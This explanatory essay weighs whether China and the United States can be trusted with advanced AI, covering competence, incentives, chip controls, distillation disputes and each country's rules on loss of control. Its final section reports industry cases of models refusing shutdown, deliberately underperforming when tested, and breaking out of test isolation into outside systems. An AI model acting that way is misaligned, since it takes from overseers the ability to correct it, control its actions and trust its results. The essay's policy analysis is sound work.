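# Whether China and the United States can be trusted to preserve human interests in the development of advanced AI

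## What it would mean to trust a country with advanced AI

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable models at a given time. Several of them hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. A government that controlled such systems might gain more economic and military power than any state has had before. Nearly four in five people live outside both countries and have no say in either government, but they will be affected by how the leading country uses its lead. They have reason to ask whether they could rely on either country to look after them, and Americans and Chinese have reason to ask the same about their own governments.

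Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. On December 2 three federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" about encryption, as The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), and by "SI companies" they meant today's AI companies. The lower-case word "superintelligence" keeps its older meaning.

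Officials in each country tend to present the other as the danger. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) describes the dispute as of September. President Donald Trump resists stricter regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the US, and has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins". US officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. Chinese officials reply that Washington wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

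Opinion elsewhere is divided. Between February and June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among the places where people trust China more than its Western rivals to regulate AI. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Clear majorities in 11 of those countries think China has passed the US in AI capability, but China trails on trust. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reports on a survey that found trust falling in both countries' leadership. Such answers are hard to interpret because someone who distrusts a country with AI may doubt its engineers' skill, its leaders'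 aims or its promises, and a general question about trust doesn't separate these doubts.

### Competence, intentions and promises

Trust in competence is confidence that an actor can keep its AI under control. Good aims do not guarantee that ability. In 1955 the US government licensed a polio vaccine to protect children, but one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, accidentally shipped batches that contained live virus. The batches caused about 40,000 cases of polio, paralysed some 200 children and killed ten.

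Trust in intentions is confidence that an actor in control of powerful AI would use it with regard for other people. A skilled actor can still lack that regard. In January 2007, the Chinese military hit one of China's own ageing weather satellites with a missile, which is difficult to do. The operation went as planned, but the plan gave little weight to anyone else. The collision left more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris in orbits that other countries' spacecraft use.

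Trusting a country's promises means being confident that it will keep an agreement even when it would gain by breaking it. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and it donated more than a billion doses of vaccine to the effort. The same government signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them, including smallpox weapons.

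So evidence that a country is trustworthy in one way is weak evidence that it is trustworthy in the others, and an argument that confuses them will go wrong. A country with a strong record on human rights may still have laboratories that cannot contain a dangerous model, and a government that strictly controls its companies may still have bad intentions. Competence can even make bad intentions more dangerous, because a ruler can do more damage with AI systems that reliably obey than with ones that keep breaking down.

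A country's competence also depends on how rushed its developers are. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already happening in the commercial sector. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, worries more about a long period of uncertainty in which each state misjudges what its rival can do, and thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable. They disagree partly about whether a race can be open at all, since pressure to win may make developers secretive as well as hasty.

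### Which interests, and whose

"Human interests" is a broad term, so a short list is useful. Survival comes first because people's other interests depend on it. AI could threaten survival by escaping control, helping someone build a biological weapon, or contributing to a war between nuclear powers.

Another human interest is freedom from permanent domination. Past tyrannies could be overthrown partly because rulers needed soldiers, clerks and workers, who could refuse to obey. AI that did all those jobs would remove that check. The worry applies to any government, and equally to a company or a small group of officials.

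The last item is a share in the benefits: income, medicine, knowledge, and some say in how they are distributed. A country could keep everyone alive and free while its own firms collected nearly all the gains. People around the world are not confident they will get a share. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports Pew's findings from the 37 countries, which include widespread pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

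A government's interests, its citizens' interests and humanity's interests overlap a good deal. No government gains from a machine that nobody can switch off. But these interests can diverge, as a recent case shows. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and decided to withhold their methods. They say they test their models' code-breaking abilities partly because finding flaws early gives defenders time to act.

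Repairing an encryption flaw helps people in Brazil and India as much as it helps Americans. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has more mixed interests, because it breaks foreign codes as well as helping to protect American ones. An unrepaired flaw is useful for breaking codes, even though ordinary Americans rely on the same encryption. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited these flaws, and the agency publicly urged a move to newer standards, which counts in its favour. But the companies are not publishing exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long the US government had the knowledge to itself. The same doubt would arise in China, where rules in force since 2021 require companies to report security flaws in their products to a ministry within two days.

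### The technology in plain words

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs score well on examples and tasks chosen by engineers. The engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and they can only partly work it out from the numbers afterwards. This accounts for much of the difficulty of trusting anyone with AI, because even a well-intentioned developer may not know exactly what it has made.

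Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and making those goals good ones. People often forget the second part, but a system that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes does what its developers intended and may still leave everyone else worse off. Alignment therefore requires both the competence to make a system follow its developers' goals and the good intentions to choose goals that deserve to be followed.

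Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It might happen suddenly, if a system copied itself onto computers its developers do not run and resisted removal. It might also happen slowly, as officials and companies hand over so many decisions to AI systems that switching them off would wreck the economy or leave the country undefended.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human work. If the leader's AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could widen quickly, and people would have less time to examine each new model before the next one arrived. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on an index that combines many tests of ability, and scored above the earlier trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The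 Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, linked the result to the discussion of AI's role in AI research, but cautioned that it was one data point.

Compute, the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run AI, is the most lopsided part of the contest. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the US has 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 and China has about 10%, and new capacity is doubling every nine months. Chips are also physical objects that a government can count and refuse to sell.

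An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains that an open-source model also includes the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can monitor how people use the model, refuse requests and withdraw it, but nobody can do these things once the weights are public.

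When the nonprofit SaferAI tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for weapons as well as medicine, the model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the model's successor, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each.

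But open models spread the benefits of AI in a way that closed ones do not. Mozilla points to a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, and to East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Anyone who scores a country on its open models has to decide how to weigh these benefits against the risks.

### Who "China" and "the United States" are

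Particular people and organisations train a country's models and sign its agreements, and they want different things. In the US, private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the strongest models. The president sets the overall direction, the Commerce Department decides which chips may go to China, and the security agencies both buy from the AI companies and monitor them. These actors disagree in public. Trump argues against more regulation, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development on safety grounds. Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, and concedes that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation with China". ABC News also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants more American open-source models to counter the Chinese ones. That would loosen the control over models that many safety researchers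 want to keep.

In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping has more ways to direct companies, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, requires them to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. But Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) compete hard with one another, and all four publish open-weight models, which Beijing cannot get back after their release, even if it punishes the company. Public statements from China also differ, at least in tone. In the week when the Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering", Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

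Whom one has to trust therefore depends on whether the question is about competence, intentions or promises. For competence, the engineers and managers who run the laboratories matter most. The intentions that matter more are those of whoever could take command of a powerful system in a crisis, which might be a company's chief executive one year and a president or a party leader the next. Whether a promise can be trusted depends on who can enforce it. An American president can often undo a predecessor's commitments, and Xi, who has faced no term limit as president since 2018, can change his own with few people able to object. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose involving companies through an "AI cartel" in which leading firms would join leading states in setting and enforcing standards.

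### How far apart they are

Judging by public evidence from late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed models, which are American, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The overall figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which checks when a public closed model first reached the score of each leading open model. On December 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other methods give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for early 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete. The cybersecurity figure is for GLM-5.3 in October and comes from Barry's *Open-weight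 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older Chinese models and reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* All these numbers compare models that the public can use, but companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption flaws while testing such models, and Chinese companies may be holding some back as well, so the gap between the leading laboratories could be larger or smaller than three months.

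## Comparing what each government stands to gain and lose

A government may protect people it does not care about if harming them would hurt the government too. So even someone who doubts the good intentions of the Chinese or American government can ask what each would gain by pushing ahead with AI and what it would lose if something went wrong.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military security | Match American AI in war and protect Chinese networks from foreign hackers | Stay ahead of China, for fear that a Chinese lead would be permanent |
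| Economic growth | Spread AI through factories, clinics and offices, despite scarce chips | Turn a large lead in chips and models into profit |
| Leaders' hold on power | AI helps the Party to watch and censor, but could also spread dissent or disorder | A boom helps politicians in office, while accidents or job losses could cost them votes |
| Pressure from companies | Rivals publish open-weight models to win users, and the state can overrule them | Rivals and investors push for quick releases, and companies lobby openly |
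| Who bears the harm | Citizens who cannot vote their leaders out, and people abroad | Citizens who can vote and sue, and people abroad who cannot vote |

### Military power and economic growth

Officials in both capitals expect AI to matter a great deal in war. In April 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). President Trump's agenda for American AI includes "national and economic security and dominance", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

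Some American officials think that the first country to build superintelligence would win for good. Thompson (2026) interviewed Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, for *How China Thinks About AI*. Sheehan says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds this view and believes a Chinese superintelligence could wreck American cyber and nuclear forces and leave the US permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this and reports that people who work on nuclear security find it very hard to accept.

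A government might accept a serious risk of AI disaster if it believes the winner of the race takes everything, because coming second would then look about as bad. That gamble is foolish if the winner gets only an ordinary military advantage, which the loser can blunt with its own weapons. The belief that the winner takes everything can do damage even if it is false. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, which makes those companies' most advanced chips, even if it would otherwise have left the island alone.

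The economic incentives differ more. China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of 2025, aims to put AI into most of what the country does. *2026* (Cowhig, 2026), a translator's introduction to Chinese security writing, lists the plan's fields as science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Sheehan says that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it is a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas.

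Judged only by what each would lose, China has more reason than the United States to go slowly at the frontier of AI development. China mainly wants better factories and hospitals, and it can get much of that from existing models, while American companies have promised investors something much more powerful.

But that advantage may not last. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies are more interested in AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both state AGI as their goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expressed the same commitment at an investor meeting in May, according to a leaked transcript. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans tend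 to expect software to improve itself quickly. Qian suspects that each side expects the kind of progress it is equipped to make, since China has factories but few advanced chips and the US has the reverse. If so, China's patience comes partly from a shortage of chips, and its researchers may become less patient when they get more.

### What the Party fears

AI makes it easier to monitor what people say and identify those who are organising, which is useful to the Chinese Communist Party because it allows no organised opposition. China's AI Plus plan covers public safety and law enforcement, and the Center for American Progress describes China as the top exporter of surveillance equipment. But AI also makes it easier for the Party's opponents to reach a large audience, and officials worry about that a good deal.

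Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described the risks of AI in an essay on September 13, in a magazine that the internet regulator publishes. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site, lists six risks in Chen's order. The first is to "political security". Chen writes that hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours, and that this directly threatens China's political system and ideology. The second is cyberattacks, and he cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of models that make hacking easier. The third is espionage, for which he also blames Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. The other three are foreign monopoly of the technology, strain on law and public administration, and the changing nature of war, for which he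 cites the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

None of the six is about an AI system escaping its developers. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, points out that the essay does not mention human extinction. The essay also omits the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development, which were in the news that week, according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) similarly concludes that the Party as a whole worries most about losing political control.

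Chen's job partly explains this, since he runs an intelligence service and an American spy chief would probably also write about espionage and hacking. Other parts of the Chinese state do discuss loss of control. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that on July 17 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying of a state research institute wrote that recent cases of models overstepping their limits do not prove a general loss of control, but do show that safety measures are falling behind capabilities. The leadership therefore knows about the danger, but it is less clear that the officials who guard the Party's power would give it priority over rumours and espionage.

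Chen wants a platform to supervise AI risks, stricter security reviews, faster legislation and more research on chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His remedies don't include slowing down. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

### Whether fear for the regime leads to cooperation

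The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, sees hope in the Chinese Communist Party's self-interest. The Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The Center thinks Party leaders probably believe they control Chinese laboratories and are most afraid that an American one will rush out a dangerous model under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, self-interest alone gives Beijing a reason to find out how the US plans to prevent this.

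Much of this is convincing. China's leaders treat online rumours as a threat to the political system, so they are very unlikely to ignore software that shuts down banks or power stations. They also cannot deal with the danger alone, because they have no authority over what American companies train.

The argument is weakest where it moves from fear to cooperation. A government that fears an American accident wants Americans to be careful, but it need not accept any limits itself. If Chinese leaders believe their own laboratories are under control, they will see little point in such limits. They can also respond by protecting their networks better, cutting them off from foreign ones, or building AI systems to fight off intruders. Most of Chen's proposals are for defences of this kind, which China could build without American help.

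Fear of disorder can also lead officials to hide bad news. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a disease that resembled SARS. A useful agreement on AI accidents would require Chinese officials to tell foreigners quickly about similarly embarrassing events.

The Center's argument therefore gives Beijing a good reason to talk, ask for information and set up an emergency line, but a much weaker reason to let outsiders inspect Chinese laboratories or to stop a promising project. A serious accident in China with a Chinese model would probably change that, since leaders could no longer treat the problem as a foreign one.

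### Competition among companies

American AI companies mostly sell access to closed models. Free Chinese models are only about three months behind, so an American company has about three months to charge extra for a new model. If it spends two of those months on additional safety tests, it has only about one left, and it will lose customers to its American competitors.

The Center for American Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier", and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk have all backed the idea, but Catherine Thorbecke, writing in The Straits Times, calls the slogan "incredibly hollow". Anthropic and OpenAI's conduct lends her view some support. After their models hacked outside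 systems in July, both companies paused training on new models, but they largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause.

The companies may still be sincere. Each would lose by slowing down alone, and Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit production, so the companies might break the law if they agreed to slow down without the government's help. Bessent made that help look unlikely on September 8, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

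It is hard to measure how much investors add to the pressure. The Center asserts that they add a lot. This is plausible, because a company that raised money by promising to be first will find it awkward to announce that it prefers caution. But executives have some room to resist. Puel notes that Altman announced OpenAI was suspending its plans to go public, so at least one chief executive was willing to make investors wait.

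Chinese companies compete just as hard, though they are further behind. Chorzempa says they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the difficult work on alignment and security to the Americans and then borrow the results. This saves money but is a poor way to keep a powerful model under control, because American companies may keep their best safety methods secret, and a method that works on one model may fail on another trained differently.

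Open-weight releases suit a country that is short of chips, because a Chinese company does not need enough computing power to serve the whole world if users run its model on their own machines. Publishing the weights also undercuts American companies' prices and wins goodwill in poorer countries. China's AI Plus plan promotes both open-source technology and AI assistance to the developing world. Open releases have even won China some allies in the US. The Trump administration reportedly considered action against Chinese open-weight models, then held off after American technology companies objected. It also left these models out of the unpublished framework it uses to review American releases. The Center for American Progress observes that, as a result, Chinese models faced far fewer restrictions in the US in September than American models did.

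Releasing models openly is an odd strategy for a Party so attached to control. A model that finds holes in American software will also find them in Chinese software, and Beijing cannot recall it once it is released. Some experts took Xi's July remarks on safety as a hint that Beijing might restrict open releases if they caused security problems. Such a restriction would be entirely self-interested, but it would also protect hospitals and banks in other countries from hackers.

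### Whether voters and judges can correct the course

Americans have ways to change their government's incentives that Chinese citizens lack, and most Americans seem to want a change. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly.

Public support for slower AI has had a limited effect on policy so far. People can tell a pollster they want slower AI without acting on it, and they may also want to stay ahead of China or care more about prices when they vote. Timing is another obstacle. Americans next elect a president in November 2028, and at the current rate of growth the world will have about six times as much computing power by then as it has now.

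Legal remedies are also slow. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over one of the July hacks, other groups have sued to make the administration publish its framework for releases, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. These measures are useful, and the Chinese system has little like them, but investigations usually begin after the damage is done. Boeing, for example, rushed out its 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, and its employees misled the US regulator about the flight-control software. Two crashes, off Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days before the US did. Boeing settled the criminal case in 2021.

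The president's own officials have made the fastest correction in American AI policy. In 2026 they used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and they got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. This shows that an administration hostile to regulation will step in when it is frightened enough. However, the Center for American Progress describes the arrangement as a de facto secret licensing system. While the rules stay secret, voters and judges cannot easily tell whether officials are using them to prevent disasters or to reward friendly companies.

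Chinese leaders can stop a company at least as fast as the US government can, and a hostile court won't block them. But China's system is much worse at correcting the leaders themselves. The government kept its strict "zero-COVID" lockdown policy for almost three years and dropped it in December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities. Public anger evidently has some influence on policy in China, but people had to take personal risks to express it, and by then the policy had gone on far too long.

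Elections and courts protect people better from slow harms, such as an unfair division of the profits or a gradual abuse of power, than from sudden ones, such as a company releasing a dangerous model. This counts in America's favour, because permanent domination would probably begin with gradual abuses. The two systems are closer on sudden accidents, since people in both countries have to rely on a few officials noticing the danger in time.

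### Chip controls and copied models

Since October 2022 the US has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The best argument for the policy is that if Chinese companies cannot catch up quickly, American ones have time to be more careful.

The policy has been less steady than that argument requires. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Before then, Chinese companies that could not legally buy top Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The new rule restricts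 sales to such data centres and requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). It followed a scandal at Nvidia over chief executive Jensen Huang's conduct, which in the Wall Street Journal's view influenced the rule.

Money and domestic politics seem to have shaped the policy along with security, since a government that saw these chips purely as a danger, or wanted only to hold China back, would not sell them for a commission. Chinese officials nonetheless see one consistent purpose. The fourth item on Chen's list is the complaint that certain countries use "national security" as a pretext to monopolise technology, and Xi said in July that countries should not put their own security above that of others.

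The history of the controls helps explain this suspicion. The Cairo Review traces them partly to AI safety researchers, who proposed limits on compute as a general protection against misuse. By 2022 American policymakers had turned the idea into a policy aimed mainly at China. The essay also notes that Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", later became a strong advocate of winning it. A Chinese official may therefore suspect that someone who calls for both slower AI development and fewer chips for China is trying to hold China back.

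That inference is too hasty, because someone who honestly fears both runaway AI and dictatorship would support both policies. Chinese law also obliges companies to help the state with intelligence work, so the essay goes too far in playing down the security case on the grounds that China's leading AI companies are civilian and have little or no connection with the army. But the policy is just as much of an obstacle to talks if its motive is honest, and Beijing cannot know Amodei's motives any better than Washington can know Xi's.

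Americans have their own grievance about distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, and its model can gain some abilities within weeks, for far less than the other company spent to develop them.

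In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Within a week Beijing accused US companies of doing the same to Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" copying. China's Commerce Ministry called this groundless and a double standard, said that developers everywhere use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on the charge (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

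The ministry is right that distillation is common, and developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the ministry's reply evades. But the American evidence has a large gap. US agencies named six companies, and Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these disclosures do not show how much of China's progress comes from copying.

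The missing figure matters for Bessent's argument that America cannot pause because China won't. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying, an American pause would slow them too, because once they caught up with the best American models they would have to make further advances themselves, with far fewer chips. If they copy only a little, they could overtake a paused America, which strengthens Bessent's case, but then theft does not explain their success. American officials can't reasonably claim both that China depends on American models and that it would advance quickly without them.

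The two disputes make it hard for either side to trust the other's motives for proposing safety measures. Chinese officials can see an American request to restrict dangerous open-weight models as an attempt to get rid of a cheap competitor, and Americans can see a Chinese request for openness and shared technology as a way to get more material to copy. The Center for American Progress suggests that both countries publish their research on alignment and control, on the grounds that it gives nobody a lasting competitive advantage. Some of it probably does, however, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a product and as a weapon.

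### What this means for everyone else

People in other countries can rely most on the two governments' self-interest to prevent disasters that would also harm China and the United States, such as an engineered pandemic or a self-copying program that attacks computers everywhere. Either government would want to prevent these even if it cared nothing for people elsewhere, provided it recognised the danger in time and did not think losing the AI race would be worse.

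Self-interest gives a government much less reason to protect outsiders when the harm stays far away. Chinese companies profit from selling surveillance systems to foreign governments, and the Party loses nothing when those governments use them against their own people. But because China needs customers and friends, people in poorer countries have capable models they can keep and adapt.

American companies also want foreign customers, and American courts and newspapers sometimes expose harm done abroad. But the November chip rule puts Brazilian and Indonesian data centres under American licensing because of what Chinese customers might do there. Anyone who builds a business on a closed American model also risks Washington withdrawing the model, as it did with Mythos and Fable.

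The rivalry gives other countries some bargaining power. China has set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the US has an international supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica. While both are looking for partners, countries such as Indonesia or Brazil can ask each for better terms. They would have less bargaining power if either China or the US pulled far ahead and no longer needed partners.

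## Checking what each country has done about AI escaping control

The best public evidence of a country's competence with AI is conduct, meaning the rules each country has made and what happened when its companies' models misbehaved. The rules range from advice that a company can ignore to laws with fines. These were the main ones as of early December 2026:

| Measure | What it asks for | Binding? | Who checks | What outsiders know about compliance |
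|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: safety frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Safeguards against many risks, including loss of control | No | Assessors, if developers hire them | Very little |
| China: registration of chatbots | Safety assessment before public release | Yes | Internet regulator | Which services passed, but not how they scored |
| China: guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Official guidance, force unclear | Regulators | Very little |
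| US: federal reviews under the June 2026 order | Government review of new frontier models | Voluntary on paper | Federal officials | Almost nothing, since the framework is secret |
| US: White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No | Auditors hired by the companies | Deadline is December 31 |
| California law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days | Yes | State officials | Plans are public, individual reports are not |
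| New York law, from January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | State officials | Not yet in force |
| Illinois law, from January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yes | Outside auditors | Not yet in force |

### What Chinese regulators have written

In two years, Chinese officials have gone from describing AI's escape from control as a remote possibility to describing parts of it as things that have happened. The change is easiest to follow in a safety framework by TC260, the state cybersecurity standards committee, which is guided by the internet regulator. In the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and so competed with people for control. Geopolitechs'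 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that this scenario appeared among indirect harms such as job losses, the electricity use of data centres and students losing their creativity, and likens the 2024 version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

The committee made the scenario more specific in September 2025, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the new version, the AI's intelligence would make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap", after which it would gather resources, copy itself and seek power. The committee also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

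The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14, 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It includes a box of cases reported by the industry. In these cases, some models kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and some broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee names no models, but the last case closely resembles an accident at OpenAI in July. The committee also writes in the preface that AI has started to speed up its own development, and that people need to watch whether the pace and direction of that development will escape their control.

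The committee also acknowledges that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open-weight models, and it criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them. Both criticisms are fair, and the first shows that the document is not purely patriotic.

All this is good evidence that Chinese experts understand the danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly treats the second version as an account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China think about AI risks. But the frameworks provide little evidence of what happens inside a laboratory, because no company has to follow them. The first version relied on government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny for enforcement, and innovation is still the first priority in the third.

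China requires companies to register their chatbots, but the safety tests for registration mainly cover what a chatbot tells people, especially about politics. A model could pass all of them and still be able to break out of a test environment. Registration also applies only to public services, so a company can train a more dangerous model and use it internally without registering it.

China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, come closer to addressing the problem. The Straits Times reports that they list "operational loss of control" as a risk, require developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These aims are sensible, but a duty to "improve" sets no minimum standard for companies to meet. China's standards allow developers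 to commission outside assessments, and Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Stricter rules may follow. Sun Xiaobo, a Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law.

Xi gave the subject political weight in his speech of July 17, when he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The institute campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development and collected such statements to show that Beijing is willing to coordinate, so it had a reason to pick the most encouraging ones.

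Official commentary on the speech was much milder. Two days later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), whose title takes up Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The article lists the dangers of biased algorithms, people seeing only one point of view, misuse of data and a widening gap between rich and poor, but not loss of human control. The regulators' September framework, however, does repeat Xi's stronger demand that AI always remain under human control.

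### How much weight to give the *Qiushi* article

On November 16 *Qiushi* itself published a much darker warning. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), summarizes it as saying that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. English speakers usually use "intelligence explosion" to mean recursive self-improvement that escapes its makers' control. Some Chinese readers take the original phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence, which would make the warning less specific.

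Matt Sheehan calls the article's language on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article could also be read as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It does not call for slowing AI development.

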